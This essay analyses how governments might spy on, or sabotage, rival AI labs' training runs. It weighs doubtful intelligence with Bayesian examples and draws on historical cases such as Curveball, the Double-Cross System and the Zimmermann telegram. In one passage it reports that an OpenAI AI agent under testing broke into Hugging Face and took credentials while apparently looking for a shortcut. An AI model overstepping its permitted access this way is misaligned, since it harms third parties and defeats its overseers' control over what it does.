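A chip maker's delivery records or a power company's connection date can show when a new site will be able to start work. Suppliers closer to the model may know more. A company that tests an unreleased model knows roughly when the developer plans to release it, and a firm that provides training data can tell which skills the lab is trying to improve. But a release date is a poor guide to when training ends, since a lab may use a finished model internally for months before releasing it.

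Suppliers also hold passwords and keys that open their customers' systems. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, disclosed an attack that had reached some of its internal datasets and credentials. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the company did not yet know whether customer data was affected. The attacker does not appear to have reached run schedules or cluster locations. Large labs keep that information elsewhere, but a smaller developer might store a checkpoint and a description of its training on the same outside platform.

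### How long access lasted and who noticed

| Case | How long access lasted | How it came to light | Run schedules or cluster locations |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI conference room, 2026 | About two days for the device; unclear for the other recordings | OpenAI staff found the device | Not reported; full contents not public |
| OpenAI messaging, 2023 | Not public | Not public; executives told staff in April 2023 | No public evidence |
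| Salt Typhoon | Varied by company; the wider campaign dates from at least 2021 | Partly from traces of the same group in US government networks | No public evidence |
| Exchange Online, 2023 | At least six weeks | The State Department noticed unusual access to its mail | No public evidence |
| Ray servers | At least seven months for the first campaign | Oligo's researchers found compromised servers | No public evidence |
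| Impersonation of AI insiders, 2026 | No successful access reported | Proofpoint traced the messages | No public evidence |

The access in these cases lasted long enough for a spy to follow a training run, though nobody is known to have done so. Six weeks in the right mailbox or scheduler would cover most of a 58-day run, and seven months could cover several.

The State Department detected the Exchange Online intruders through an alert its staff had built on detailed logs, which Microsoft sold as an extra at the time. Many of the other victims had no such logs and learned of the intrusion from someone else. A lab with less detailed records might know that an intruder had been in its network but not which files they had opened.

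The lack of public evidence that schedules have been stolen is less reassuring because companies don't have to reveal such thefts. Data breach laws mostly protect personal information, and a training schedule contains none. According to OODA Loop, OpenAI's executives kept the 2023 intrusion from the public because the hacker had taken nothing about customers or partners. They thought the hacker was acting privately rather than for another country, and they didn't inform the FBI. The public learned of the intrusion from the press more than a year later.

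Stock market rules may improve this slightly. American listed companies must disclose cyber incidents that would matter to investors, and Constantin reports that Anthropic became a listed company in November 2026. But a company could reasonably decide that investors don't care whether a foreign government knows when one training run will finish.

Nearly all of these cases also concern Western victims. In September 2026, Chen Yixin, the head of China's Ministry of State Security, listed espionage and data leaks among his country's main AI risks (Martin, 2026, *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*). He named two American models as signs of a leap in hacking capability but did not accuse anyone of using them against China. American spying on Chinese technology companies is plausible, since documents Snowden leaked showed that the NSA had broken into the network of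 Huawei, which now makes AI chips. It is not publicly known whether the NSA has done anything similar to DeepSeek or Alibaba.

### Why spying can look like preparation for sabotage

An intruder who wants to read a scheduler and one who wants to stop a training run have to do much of the same work. Both need a way in, some understanding of how the cluster is organized, and an account with enough privileges. If the lab detects the intrusion at that stage, the traces may be identical in either case. An administrator account that can view every job can often cancel jobs too, so an intruder who only wants to spy may also be able to disrupt a run.

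Suppose that 5% of intrusions into AI clusters are preparations for sabotage and the rest are espionage. A lab discovers that an intruder controls an account that can cancel jobs. If 90% of saboteurs would have such an account at that point, and 50% of spies would have one because the privileges come together, the probability of sabotage is:

P = (0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.5) ≈ 9%

The discovery raises the probability only from 5% to 9%, even though it sounds alarming. These percentages are invented, and the lab would not know the real ones. A government that expected sabotage, perhaps because its rival had threatened it, would start from a much higher probability and could reach the opposite conclusion from the same traces.

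Hardware faults also make it harder to tell whether an intruder disrupted training. Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training its largest Llama 3 model, or about one every three hours. At that rate, the chance of at least one interruption in any given hour is about 28%. If an intruder who only read files had connected ten times, around three of those visits would have been followed within an hour by an unrelated failure. Investigators reviewing the logs might easily conclude that the intruder had caused those failures.

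An intruder's choice of target sometimes reveals its purpose. In 2024 American agencies warned that Volt Typhoon, a Chinese group, had been inside some American infrastructure networks for at least five years. They concluded that it was preparing to disrupt services in a crisis, partly because its targets and behavior did not fit ordinary espionage. A water utility, for example, has few secrets worth years of a foreign government's effort. An AI cluster is worth both spying on and disabling, so its owner can infer little about an intruder's purpose from the choice of target.

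Damage isn't a reliable sign of intent either. The people who mined cryptocurrency on other companies' Ray clusters wanted money, but they took computing power that the owners' jobs needed. A spy who copies too much at once could slow a training run by accident. The attack on Hugging Face came from an AI agent that OpenAI was testing on its ability to find known software flaws. The attack was not espionage or sabotage by a foreign state; the agent had apparently gone looking for a shortcut. Hugging Face's first public account did not identify OpenAI as the source, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. For some days, outsiders knew that somebody had taken credentials from an important AI company but could not tell why.

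A lab that discovers an intruder has to respond before it knows whether the intruder was spying or sabotaging. It will probably lock accounts, replace passwords and keys, and check that nobody has altered its code or checkpoints, and it may pause the training run in the meantime. A spy who changed nothing can therefore delay a run by being caught, and the delay looks like the result of sabotage.

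Labs can reduce the ambiguity by separating the accounts that read a scheduler from those that control it, and by keeping logs that an intruder can't alter. Suppose, in the example above, that this separation left only 5% of spies with an account that could cancel jobs, while 90% of saboteurs still obtained one. Finding that an intruder held such an account would raise the probability of sabotage from 5% to about 49%. If the intruder's account was read-only, the lab could be fairly sure that the account had changed nothing, but it would still have to check whether the intruder had others.

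## How to tell a true report from error, fabrication or deception

A spy can copy a scheduler entry or quote an engineer exactly and still send back a misleading report. This can happen in four ways.

The source may be honest but mistaken. An infrastructure engineer who sees a top-priority job running on 36,000 chips may report that the lab has started training its next flagship model, when the job is a test of new chips.

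The information may be out of date. The source in the invented lab correctly placed the reinforcement learning run at Site B, but the lab had moved it to Site A by the time an analyst read the report.

The source may invent the information. For example, a lab might move a paid informant to a team that has nothing to do with training. He would no longer see the schedule, but his payments would stop if he admitted it, so he might keep sending plausible finishing dates.

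The target may plant the information. A lab that suspects a leak could let a few employees hear that its most important run is going to Site C while keeping it at Site A. An employee who passes this on may believe it. Or the lab's government may have caught the source and be dictating the reports.

A check that catches one of these problems may miss the others. Mulligan mentions an AI system that used facial movements and eye gaze to distinguish liars from truth-tellers with 98% accuracy in a laboratory, though he expects it to do worse in the field. Even a perfect lie detector would not flag the engineer who misread the job or the employee who believed the rumor about Site C, because neither is lying.

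### How much one report should change

Bayes' rule gives the probability that a claim is true once new evidence has arrived. Here H means that a given site hosts the decisive run, and E means that a source names that site:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / [P(E | H) × P(H) + P(E | not H) × P(not H)]

Suppose an analyst starts by giving the site a 5% chance of hosting the run. The source names the site 80% of the time when it does host the run and 10% of the time when it doesn't. After one report, the probability is:

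P = (0.80 × 0.05) / (0.80 × 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.95) ≈ 30%

This may seem low for a fairly good source, but false reports can come from many more sites than correct ones. If 20 sites were equally likely to have the run and one such source reported on each, there would on average be 0.8 correct reports of the run and 1.9 false ones from the other 19 sites. Only about 30% of the reports naming a site would be right.

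A second independent report with the same error rates raises the probability much more, because it starts from 30% instead of 5%. But a second report that just repeats the first adds nothing, because it would have arrived whether or not the first was true.

| Evidence | Probability that the site hosts the run |
|---|---|
| No reports | 5% |
| One source names the site | 30% |
| A second, independent source also names it | 77% |
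| The second source only repeats the first | 30% |
| The second source is independent and doesn't name the site | 9% |

The last row is easy to forget, since nobody files a report saying that a source failed to mention something.

People also tend to either accept an uncertain report completely or reject it completely, according to Heuer's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), which is based on articles he wrote for the CIA's analysts. Suppose a report that a run has moved to a bigger cluster is 75% likely to be true, and that if the run has moved, it is 75% likely to end this month. The chance that the run has moved and will end this month is 56%, but an analyst who treats the move as certain will say 75%.

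### When two sources heard the same rumor

Two reports are independent if an error in one doesn't make the same error in the other more likely. This is hard to establish. For example, a technician at Site A and a recruiter at headquarters may never have met, yet both report that "the big run" is going to Site B. Each heard it secondhand from someone at a planning meeting where an executive had mentioned Site B as one of several options. Both sources are honest, but their reports amount to a single piece of evidence, which is wrong.

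Sources may not know where a rumor started. The analyst may know even less, because intelligence services disguise their sources' identities, which can make two reports from one person look as if they came from different people.

Even a modest suspicion that two reports share an origin should greatly reduce the weight given to the second. If there is a 50% chance that the second source is repeating the same rumor, the second report would arrive 90% of the time when the site hosts the run (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8) and 55% of the time when it doesn't (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1). It would then raise the probability that the site hosts the run from 30% to 41%, instead of to the 77% it would reach if the sources were independent. With a 20% chance of a shared origin, the probability would rise to 56%.

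Analysts can check whether matching reports are independent by asking how each source knows. If a technician saw new equipment arrive and a recruiter saw colleagues transferred, their agreement counts for more than if both had heard the same rumor. Heuer warns that consistent reports feel convincing even when they are redundant or come from a very small sample. His warning applies to a government with two sources in a lab of 5,000 people.

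### Curveball

In October 2002, American intelligence agencies stated with high confidence that Iraq had biological weapons and also said it had mobile facilities for making them. Both claims were wrong. The WMD Commission, the presidential commission that investigated the failure, found in its *Case Study* that the agencies had relied mainly on one Iraqi source, codenamed Curveball. He had appeared at a German refugee center in 1999, according to CBS News reporting cited by the National Security Archive. German intelligence questioned him and shared the results.

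Between January 2000 and September 2001, the US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) circulated almost 100 reports from one source on mobile facilities. The 2002 assessment attributed its conclusion to "multiple sensitive sources", but the other three had supplied only one report each. One of them later took back his story. The CIA had already judged another to be a fabricator, and the DIA had issued a warning about him in May 2002 but didn't withdraw his report, so it still appeared in the assessment.

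The commission also found that frequent briefings on one subject made claims seem confirmed even when all the information came from the same person. If an analyst applied Bayes' rule with the error rates used above and treated four reports from one source as independent, a 5% estimate would rise to more than 99%.

The DIA saw its role as passing reports on and did not try to establish whether Curveball was telling the truth. CIA analysts believed him because his reports were detailed, technically plausible and consistent with what the analysts already thought. The 2002 assessment called him "credible", apparently meaning only that his story was technically possible, which is not how most readers would understand the word.

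One CIA officer objected that the supposed corroboration showed only that Curveball had been to the places he described, not that he knew about any weapons work there. Analysts could easily make the same mistake with a data center. A source who correctly describes the gates, the cooling plant and the layout has probably been inside, but an electrician could give the same description without knowing what the chips are computing.

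Satellite images showed a wall across the route that Curveball said the mobile laboratories used. Analysts speculated that Iraq had put up a temporary wall to deceive them. A CIA memorandum cited inspectors' years of unsuccessful searches as an indication that the laboratories were "well hidden". But finding a laboratory would have supported the claim, so failing to find one had to count against it, at least a little. An analyst who takes a busy cluster as proof of a secret training run, and a quiet one as proof that the lab has hidden the run, has no way to discover that there is no run.

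The CIA finally questioned Curveball in March 2004, a year after the invasion, and recalled his reports that May. Travel records had shown that he was outside Iraq in 1998, when he claimed to have been present at a fatal accident there. The agency suspected he had lied to obtain asylum and found no evidence that anyone had directed him. Iraq gained nothing from his lies, and he appears to have been a fabricator acting on his own.

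It is less clear who was responsible for believing him. The Los Angeles Times' *How U.S. Fell Under the Spell of 'Curveball'* reports that the senior German officer on the case said his service had always told the Americans the account was unproven. But according to the WMD Commission, a CIA division chief recalled that a representative of the service handling Curveball had privately called him a possible fabricator and said the service would deny this if pressed. The doubts circulated inside the CIA but never reached Secretary of State Colin Powell, who presented Curveball's claims to the United Nations.

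Withdrawing a false report doesn't undo its effects. In psychology experiments that Heuer describes, people kept their first impressions even after learning that the evidence for them was false. They had already thought of reasons why those impressions made sense. If a government spent three months believing that a rival's decisive training run was at Site B, its analysts would probably keep looking for it there even after the source admitted the report was false.

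### The Double-Cross System

Planting information takes more organization than inventing it. The classic case is the Double-Cross System, through which Britain fed Germany false intelligence during the Second World War. MI5, Britain's domestic security service, turned 120 German spies into double agents, who pretended to still work for Germany. Masterman (1972), in *The Double-Cross System in the War of 1939 to 1945*, claimed that the British "actively ran and controlled" German espionage in their country. Masterman was an Oxford historian who had chaired the committee that coordinated the deception, and he wrote the book in 1945 as an official report.

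The Germans would believe an important lie only from someone with a long record of telling the truth. Masterman's committee therefore met weekly to decide what true information Britain could safely give away. Where possible, double agents actually made the trips they reported so they would get the details right.

The most successful of MI5's double agents was Juan Pujol, a Spaniard codenamed GARBO. He and his case officer invented 27 sub-agents, according to MI5's *Agent GARBO*. In November 1942 he sent Germany an accurate report of a convoy sailing for the Allied landings in North Africa, in a letter that MI5 had timed to arrive too late. The Germans regretted the delay and called his latest reports "magnificent".

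Accuracy is a weaker test of a source than whether they have ever revealed something the target needed to keep secret. The double agent GARBO would have scored very well on accuracy. A source who correctly names every training run, but always a week after it ends, has given away almost nothing a lab would need to protect. However, an honest source with slow communications would look exactly the same.

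On June 9, 1944, three days after the Normandy landings, GARBO reported that they were a diversion and that the main attack would come near Calais. According to MI5, Germany kept 21 divisions in that area through July and August. GARBO's report wasn't the only reason, because Hitler had expected an attack there from the beginning, and the Allies also used fake radio traffic and dummy landing craft. Masterman thought it pointless to ask which part of the plan had contributed most.

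The spies' reports and the radio signals that the Germans intercepted were part of the same deception plan, so to a German analyst they seemed to confirm each other. An intercept and a human report can therefore share an origin even though different people collected them by different methods. The British also kept their double agents' reports from resembling each other too closely, so small differences between two accounts don't prove that they are independent.

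Another agreeing report can even make a claim less likely to be true. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a lab's government controls all of a rival's sources in that lab. Controlled sources never name the site that hosts the training run, and if the site in question doesn't host it, there is a 50% chance that they all name that site anyway. Sources that aren't controlled are independent and have the error rates used earlier. One report naming the site raises the probability that it hosts the run from 5% to 16%, a second raises it to 20%, and a third lowers it to 18%. Honest sources sometimes miss the run even when it is there, so they are less likely to be unanimous with each one added, whereas controlled sources can agree as often as their controllers want.

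German spy-masters also defended their double agents. An officer's prestige, and probably his income, depended on the people he had recruited, so he went to great lengths to protect them from doubts in Berlin. The British had little success planting tempting recruits for the Germans to find, but the Germans trusted spies they had found themselves and the British had then turned. A service therefore can't assume that a source is safe just because the service made the first approach.

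Fabricators worried the British too. A man codenamed OSTRO gave the Germans reports from invented agents in England, which he based on rumor and guesswork. Masterman's committee feared that he might name the correct invasion area by accident. A fabricator who guesses often enough about training runs will also sometimes be right, and the people he reports to could trust him for years because of one correct date.

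A lab and its government would probably struggle to repeat the British success on that scale, which Masterman attributed partly to extraordinary luck. Britain was largely cut off from the Continent between 1940 and 1944, and secret sources let the British see that Berlin believed the reports. AI researchers travel and talk to outsiders, and a lab would have trouble finding out which of its lies a rival believed. To fool someone who could read the scheduler, it would also have to falsify records that its own engineers need. Misleading one source with a rumor about Site C would be much easier.

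A failed deception can help the side it was meant to fool. Masterman worried that if the Germans saw through a double agent, they might use his false messages to work out where the landings would really take place. Similarly, a government that realized a lab was steering it toward Site C could rule out Site C.

### Fabrication with language models

Mulligan argues that language models make fabrication easier and harder to detect. GARBO and his case officer wrote 315 letters averaging 2,000 words each, and GARBO often worked six to eight hours a day. A language model could produce about as much text in an afternoon. A source could give a model the names of colleagues, the structure of the organization and his own past reports, then ask for new material consistent with all of it. He could run the model on his own computer so that no outside company saw the request.

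Someone with a plausible job title but no real access could use AI to forge evidence in order to be recruited. Fabricators who produced convincing photographs or documents used to have an intelligence service behind them in most cases, but now they need only widely available software. One might forge a training log, including hardware faults and a disappointing test in the third week. Mulligan says that sources may already be using AI in this way but gives no cases.

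He nevertheless expects human sources to become more valuable. One reason is that if AI makes satellite imagery and interception cheap for everyone, a government will gain its advantage from what only people can tell it. The other is that AI will flood technical channels with disinformation, and people can help sort real information from fake.

The second claim, that human sources gain value as a check, doesn't follow from the first. Easier fabrication makes human reports less reliable, which by itself reduces their value. If easier fabrication doubled the rate at which sources wrongly name a site, from 10% to 20%, one report would raise the 5% estimate to 17% instead of 30%. Mulligan's conclusion holds only if AI damages technical collection more than human reporting. He accepts that human reporting is "not immune" but thinks that, unlike the technical channels, it won't be overwhelmed.

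His best example does support this. If a government generates ten fake phone calls for every genuine one and an eavesdropper can't tell them apart, an intercepted call has a 9% chance of being genuine. A human source who knows which calls took place, but not what anyone said, can raise that chance. If the source confirms 90% of the genuine calls and 10% of the fakes, a confirmed call has a 47% chance of being genuine. Without the fakes, every call would be genuine and the source's confirmation would add nothing.

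But the benefit depends on the source. A source who had lost access and was bluffing might confirm half the fake calls, and a confirmed call would then have only a 15% chance of being genuine. A well-designed deception could also fool both the source and the eavesdropper. Employees who had heard the planted rumor about Site C would sincerely confirm the fake calls about it.

Technical evidence can also expose false human sources. A satellite image and travel records contradicted Curveball, and analysts should have trusted the image. A lab can fake a thousand phone calls more easily than the electricity use of 50,000 chips, although electricity use shows only that the chips are busy. Mulligan is probably right that a human source with real access will be more valuable when fakes are common, but there may be fewer such sources, and verifying them will take more work. He acknowledges that his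 argument weakens as fewer people have access to the information, as would happen in a lab that automated its research.

### False alarms and missed runs

A government that relies on doubtful reports can act against a training run that isn't decisive or doesn't exist, or fail to act against one that is decisive. AI Frontiers gives an example of each error. The United States might see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it was surging ahead, when it was preparing a national cloud computing service. Or American intelligence might miss a powerful new model design that needed no unusual hardware.

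Better sources reduce both errors, but with a given set of sources, a government can reduce one only by accepting more of the other. The right balance depends on what each would cost. If F is the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of missing a real run, and acting in time would prevent the loss, acting makes sense when the probability of a real run is greater than:

P = F / (F + M)

A government that considers a missed run four times as bad as a false alarm should act if the probability of a run is above 20%. One report from the earlier example, which gives 30%, would be enough, even though such reports would be wrong seven times out of ten. A government that considers a false alarm four times as bad as a missed run should wait for 80%, so it should not act on that report, and even two independent reports would fall just short.

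The threshold also depends on the action. Asking another source to check takes little effort, so it makes sense even at a low probability that the report is true. Sabotaging a data center could lead to retaliation, so the threshold should be much higher. But the fear of a rival's dominance, on which MAIM rests, raises M and so lowers the threshold.

Missing a real threat can lead a government to believe in a false one later. In November 1990, American analysts judged that Iraq was unlikely to have a nuclear weapon before the late 1990s. After the Gulf War, they discovered that it had been much closer than they thought. The WMD Commission found that this experience strongly influenced later assessments and made analysts quick to attribute missing evidence to Iraqi concealment. A government that had missed a rival's AI breakthrough might likewise be inclined to see others that hadn't happened.

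A company that wants investors, customers or recruits has an incentive to exaggerate its progress, so a government that takes a lab's public statements literally is more likely to raise a false alarm. Suppose a lab says it is close to a breakthrough 90% of the time when that is true and 60% of the time when it isn't. If a government thought there was a 5% chance that the lab was close, the announcement should raise its estimate only to about 7%. Exaggeration also makes a missed breakthrough more likely, because a government that has learned to ignore a lab's claims may ignore one that is true.

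Understatement causes the same two problems in reverse. AI Frontiers suggests that China, for example, might spread false information to make its AI seem less advanced and so avoid sabotage. American officials who believed it could miss a decisive training run. If they had come to expect such tricks, they might dismiss a truthful statement that a project had failed and act against a run that no longer existed.

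Exaggerations also circulate inside the lab. Employees who don't work on a run may form their impression of it from the chief executive's interviews, then repeat it to a foreign officer as inside knowledge. The officer's report would be classified secret and seem to confirm what the company had told the press, even though it was based on those same statements.

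## What happens to a source when its information is used

A government deciding whether to act on a report has to consider the risk of losing the source, as well as the risks of a false alarm or a missed training run. If it acts and the lab works out how the government knew, the source may provide no more reports. That risk depends largely on what the government does with the information.

### Reading, disclosing and acting

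A source is safest when the government receiving the stolen information tells nobody about it. A government that learns a rival's training run will end in May might bring forward its own lab's release or change its position in a negotiation, and neither would look strange to the rival lab. The source still takes a risk with every report.

Disclosing information gives the lab reason to look for its source. Keeley (2022), writing for the Association of Former Intelligence Officers, points out that a target will typically try to stop the collection once it knows about the operation and understands the vulnerability behind it. A lab may know about the operation without understanding the vulnerability. If a foreign minister's speech includes the finishing date of the lab's most important training run, the lab knows it has a leak, but the date could have come from an engineer, an email or a cloud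 contract.

The lab can narrow its search for the source by asking who knew the disclosed facts. In the compartmentalized lab described earlier, three groups of 100 people each knew a different fact about a run, and ten coordinators knew all three. If a government speech gives only the site, the lab has 110 suspects. Adding the date and the run's importance would make the speech more convincing, but it would also narrow the suspects to the ten coordinators, unless the government had combined several sources.

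Sharing information only with allies exposes a source less, but more people could then leak it, so intelligence services withhold some information from allies too. ODNI's *Unauthorized Disclosures of Classified Information* (2011), from the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies, describes how the allied service handling Curveball refused to let the Americans question him directly, for fear that his identity would leak. Curveball was a fabricator, and the refusal protected him from questions that might have revealed this.

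Sabotage or an attack usually exposes a source most, because the lab will investigate even if nobody talks. A failure at the right site in the last week of the right run suggests that somebody knew where and when to strike. A very small disruption might pass for one of the hardware faults that interrupt big runs every few hours, but labs routinely recover from those, so it probably wouldn't achieve much more than an ordinary fault does.

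### Intelligence gain-loss

An intelligence gain-loss assessment compares what a government achieves by acting on information with what it loses if the target discovers the source. The 2018 edition of *JP 3-12*, the US military's doctrine for cyberspace operations, requires this assessment, as far as practicable, before operations in foreign networks that could compromise intelligence collection. Commanders must consider whether they could reach the same objective another way.

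The doctrine warns that the assessment is harder because many other agencies and allied countries also work in cyberspace. A military unit that disrupted a lab's scheduler could get credit for the operation while cutting off access that its own country's spies, or an ally's, had spent years working on.

*JP 3-12* also notes that access good enough for reading data may not allow a service to cause an effect, and that developing access can take a long time. This delay matters for monitoring AI because a service that needed 18 months to regain access to a lab would miss about nine consecutive 58-day training runs.

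A human source who is exposed may lose their freedom or life. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Michael Hayden said in a speech as CIA director that press leaks had helped a government prosecute and imprison one of the agency's sources and had endangered the source's family. He said the leaks immediately affected intelligence collection against a top-priority target. Hayden didn't name the source or the country, so outsiders can't check the example, but it is plausible that other potential sources would learn what happened and stay away.

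### The disclosure dilemma

A government that catches a rival breaking an agreement often wants to say so publicly. *The Disclosure Dilemma* (Carnegie and Carson 2019) argues that many governments don't because they fear revealing how they know. *Secrets in Global Governance*, by the same political scientists, calls the political gains from proving a violation "incrimination benefits" and the harm that follows when others change their behavior in response to the disclosure "adaptation costs". A government faces a dilemma only if both are substantial.

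In 1978, the United States had clear indications that Pakistan had misled it about a secret nuclear weapons program. American officials knew that publicity would help other countries put pressure on Pakistan, but kept quiet. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, by contrast, the United States published its evidence of Soviet missiles and gained a great deal of support. According to a CIA memorandum of March 1963, the Soviets would now know "exactly what mistakes to avoid in the future".

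One compromise is to publish the conclusion and leave out the evidence, which intelligence officers call scrubbing. Carnegie and Carson point out that other governments often need the omitted details in order to act, and that an accuser with a stake in the outcome isn't believable without them. Suppose a government accuses a rival of exceeding a treaty's limit on training runs, and other countries had thought there was a 5% chance of this. If the government would make the bare accusation 90% of the time when it was true and 50% of the time when it wasn't, the accusation should raise their estimate only to about 9%. If it also had to produce a scheduler record, and convincing forgeries were so hard to make that it could do this only 2% of the time when the accusation was false, the estimate would rise to about 70%. But the accused lab could tell from the record which system to secure.

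A government loses little by disclosing intelligence when the target can't adapt or would have adapted anyway. A lab can't move a data center, so revealing that a government knows the address does little harm. Revealing that it has the lab's passwords does more, because the lab can change them in an afternoon. Carnegie and Carson also observe that countries may be comfortable revealing dated information. But last year's training schedule may be worthless while the access that produced it still works, and disclosing the schedule could expose that access.

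Carnegie and Carson's proposed solution is an international organization that can receive evidence in confidence, check it and publish only its conclusion. The organization needs a reputation for being unbiased and must be good at keeping secrets, though it doesn't have to be leakproof. One official told them that member states expected a few countries known for cyber espionage to get into some of his organization's systems, but that the systems still kept everyone else out.

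That is reassuring for trade disputes or a small country's nuclear program, but less so for AI, because the United States and China have the leading labs and are also among the countries best at cyber espionage. If the accused government stole the evidence, the organization would have failed to protect the source, even if it had kept the evidence secret from 190 other governments.

### The Zimmermann telegram

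Britain found a way around the problem in 1917. That January the German foreign minister, Arthur Zimmermann, sent a coded telegram offering Mexico an alliance if the United States entered the First World War, along with help in recovering Texas, New Mexico and Arizona. British codebreakers soon read enough of it to see that it could bring the Americans into the war. But publishing it would reveal to Germany that Britain was reading its codes. It would also offend the Americans by revealing that Britain was tapping their cable, which they had let Germany use for diplomatic messages.

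The British waited more than a month while they arranged another explanation. The German embassy in Washington had forwarded the message to Mexico by commercial telegraph, and Britain obtained a copy there. This copy was in an older code and differed in details such as its date, so the Germans would probably suspect a leak in the Americas if it were published. Britain then gave the text to the American ambassador in London. American officials found their own copy in the telegraph company's files, and an American diplomat helped decode it, so Washington could present the discovery as its own.

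Newspapers published the telegram on March 1. Many Americans suspected a forgery, as one would expect with a disclosure that hides its source, until Zimmermann admitted two days later that he had sent it. The United States declared war in April, although German submarine attacks were at least as important a reason. Germany blamed treachery or carelessness across the Atlantic and kept using codes that Britain could read.

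Britain's success depended on having time and a second copy, and a government watching a training run might have neither. If the run has three weeks left, a month is too long to spend arranging a cover story. A list of which chips are working on which job may exist in only one system, so it could not plausibly have leaked from anywhere else.

### The Soviet leaders' car telephones

Sometimes a newspaper discloses the information, and the government has no chance to weigh the gain against the loss. In the 1960s the United States began listening to Soviet leaders' calls on the radio telephones in their limousines. Jack Anderson, a syndicated columnist, revealed this in the Washington Post in September 1971. According to ODNI, the Soviets then began encrypting the conversations, and the CIA reportedly never heard again from a source who had worked as a mechanic on the cars.

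A senior intelligence official similarly told New York Times reporter Burnham (1985) that Anderson's column had led to "all radios going dead" and that the calls were encrypted when they resumed. But Burnham adds that nobody knows when or how the Soviets first learned of the eavesdropping.

The dates also fit poorly with the official version. *Kissinger Allegedly Withheld Soviet Plan to Violate SALT I* (Andrews, 1984) cites unnamed sources who describe an intercepted call about a new Soviet missile, made from Leonid Brezhnev's limousine in May 1972, eight months after the column. If the sources had the date right, either the Soviets took months to react or the Americans could still read some of the calls after encryption. Burnham mentions that eavesdroppers can sometimes unscramble such conversations. The sources weren't neutral, since they were accusing Henry Kissinger of hiding the intercept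 from other officials, which his spokesman called a malicious untruth. But they had no obvious reason to invent the date.

Anderson wrote in *How We Get Inside Information on World Leaders* (1973) that President Nixon would have transcripts of private Kremlin conversations when he met Brezhnev that June. This is weaker evidence that the access survived, because the transcripts might have come from somewhere other than the cars and Anderson had an interest in showing that his column had done no harm. ODNI had the opposite interest, since its document collects examples of damage from leaks. The United States probably did lose some access because of the column, but perhaps more slowly and less completely than the official account suggests.

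### The CIA's sources in China

A service can also lose its sources without publishing or attacking anything. The New York Times reported in 2017 that China had killed or imprisoned 18 to 20 of the CIA's sources between late 2010 and the end of 2012. Foreign Policy later put the number executed at about 30.

American investigators disagreed about the cause. Some suspected a traitor and focused on Jerry Chun Shing Lee, who had left the CIA in 2007. Lee pleaded guilty in 2019 to conspiring to give China national defense information and received a 19-year sentence, but prosecutors never publicly proved that he had betrayed these sources. Other investigators thought China had broken into the internet-based system the CIA used to communicate with the sources. A third explanation is that CIA officers in China had become careless about where they met people and how they got there.

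An opinion article in Responsible Statecraft (2022) blames the agency's carelessness for the loss of sources more generally. It says internal channels did little to help John Reidy, a contractor who had tried to warn about the communications system, or the sources he wanted to save. The explanations are compatible, since a traitor might have identified a few people and the communications system might then have led China to the rest.

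No public evidence suggests that the United States exposed these people by acting on what they reported. The case therefore illustrates persistence (the probability that a source survives a given period if its information is not acted on) rather than stealth (the probability that it survives if the information is acted on). As with leaks from a lab, the risks to different sources aren't independent, because one traitor or one faulty system can expose nearly all of a service's sources at once.

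### A model of when to act

The terms *persistence* and *stealth* come from *Timing of cyber conflict* (2014), by the political scientist Robert Axelrod and his colleague Rumen Iliev. They consider someone who has a way into a target's computers, possibly with an insider's help, and must decide when to use it. They compare this to deciding when to use a double agent to mislead an enemy. Using the double agent too early means not having one for a more important occasion, but waiting too long risks the enemy finding out first.

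The holder of the access knows the current stakes, but for future periods it knows only how likely different levels are. Let P be the persistence and S the stealth over one period. Let w be the discount factor, so a gain of 1 next period is worth w today. Let V be the expected value of having the access at the start of a period, before the stakes are known.

If the holder uses the access when the stakes are s, it gains s now and has a chance S of still having the access next time. This is worth:

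s + wSV

If it waits, it gains nothing now but has the higher chance P of keeping the access:

wPV

Using the access is better when s + wSV is greater than wPV, which means when the stakes exceed the threshold:

T = w(P − S)V

The threshold is the loss in an intelligence gain-loss assessment. P − S is how much using the information raises the chance of losing the access, V is what the access would have been worth, and w discounts the loss because it comes later.

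V depends in turn on how well the holder chooses its moment. Suppose the stakes are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. They exceed T with probability 1 − T, and when they do, they exceed it by (1 − T)/2 on average. The holder can always get wPV by waiting, and it gets this excess as well whenever acting is better, so:

V = wPV + (1 − T)² / 2

With w = 0.9, P = 0.8 and S = 0.2, the threshold is T = 0.54V. Putting that into the equation gives a V of about 0.70 and a T of about 0.38. If S is 0.7 instead, V rises to about 1.37 and T falls to about 0.12. The table adds two other levels of persistence.

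| Persistence (P) | Stealth (S) | Value of access (V) | Threshold (T) | Periods in which to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.38 | 62% |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.37 | 0.12 | 88% |
| 0.95 | 0.2 | 0.78 | 0.53 | 47% |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.61 | 0.06 | 94% |

High stealth encourages action because the holder will probably be able to act again, and low persistence encourages it because there is little point in saving something that will soon disappear. In the last two rows, reducing persistence from 0.95 to 0.3 lowers the value of the access by only about a fifth but the threshold by nine-tenths. A government that expected to lose its source in a lab next month should therefore be willing to act over something fairly minor.

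Waiting is more worthwhile when the stakes are usually low but occasionally enormous. Axelrod and Iliev illustrate this with a die. If the stakes are the number rolled, P is 0.8 and S is 0.4, the best policy is to act on a 3 or higher. If the stakes instead double with each number, from 1 up to 32, the threshold rises to 4. AI development probably resembles the second die, since most training runs are routine and a few might matter enormously. A lab that has never been sabotaged can't conclude that nobody has the access to attempt it. Axelrod and Iliev make the same point about computer networks in general.

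The historical evidence for the model in "Timing of Cyber Conflict" is thin. The paper discusses Stuxnet, the computer worm that disabled about 1,000 of the 5,000 centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant and went undetected for 17 months. The paper infers that the worm had low persistence because it relied on four unknown software flaws, any of which somebody might have discovered, so the attackers were right to use it soon. But it also cites a finding that researchers independently rediscovered only 3% to 5% of browser flaws over three years. Even at 5%, there would have been an 81% chance that nobody rediscovered any of the four flaws in that time. Iran could have blocked the attack in other ways, such as by changing its equipment, but nobody outside the operation could have measured how likely that was.

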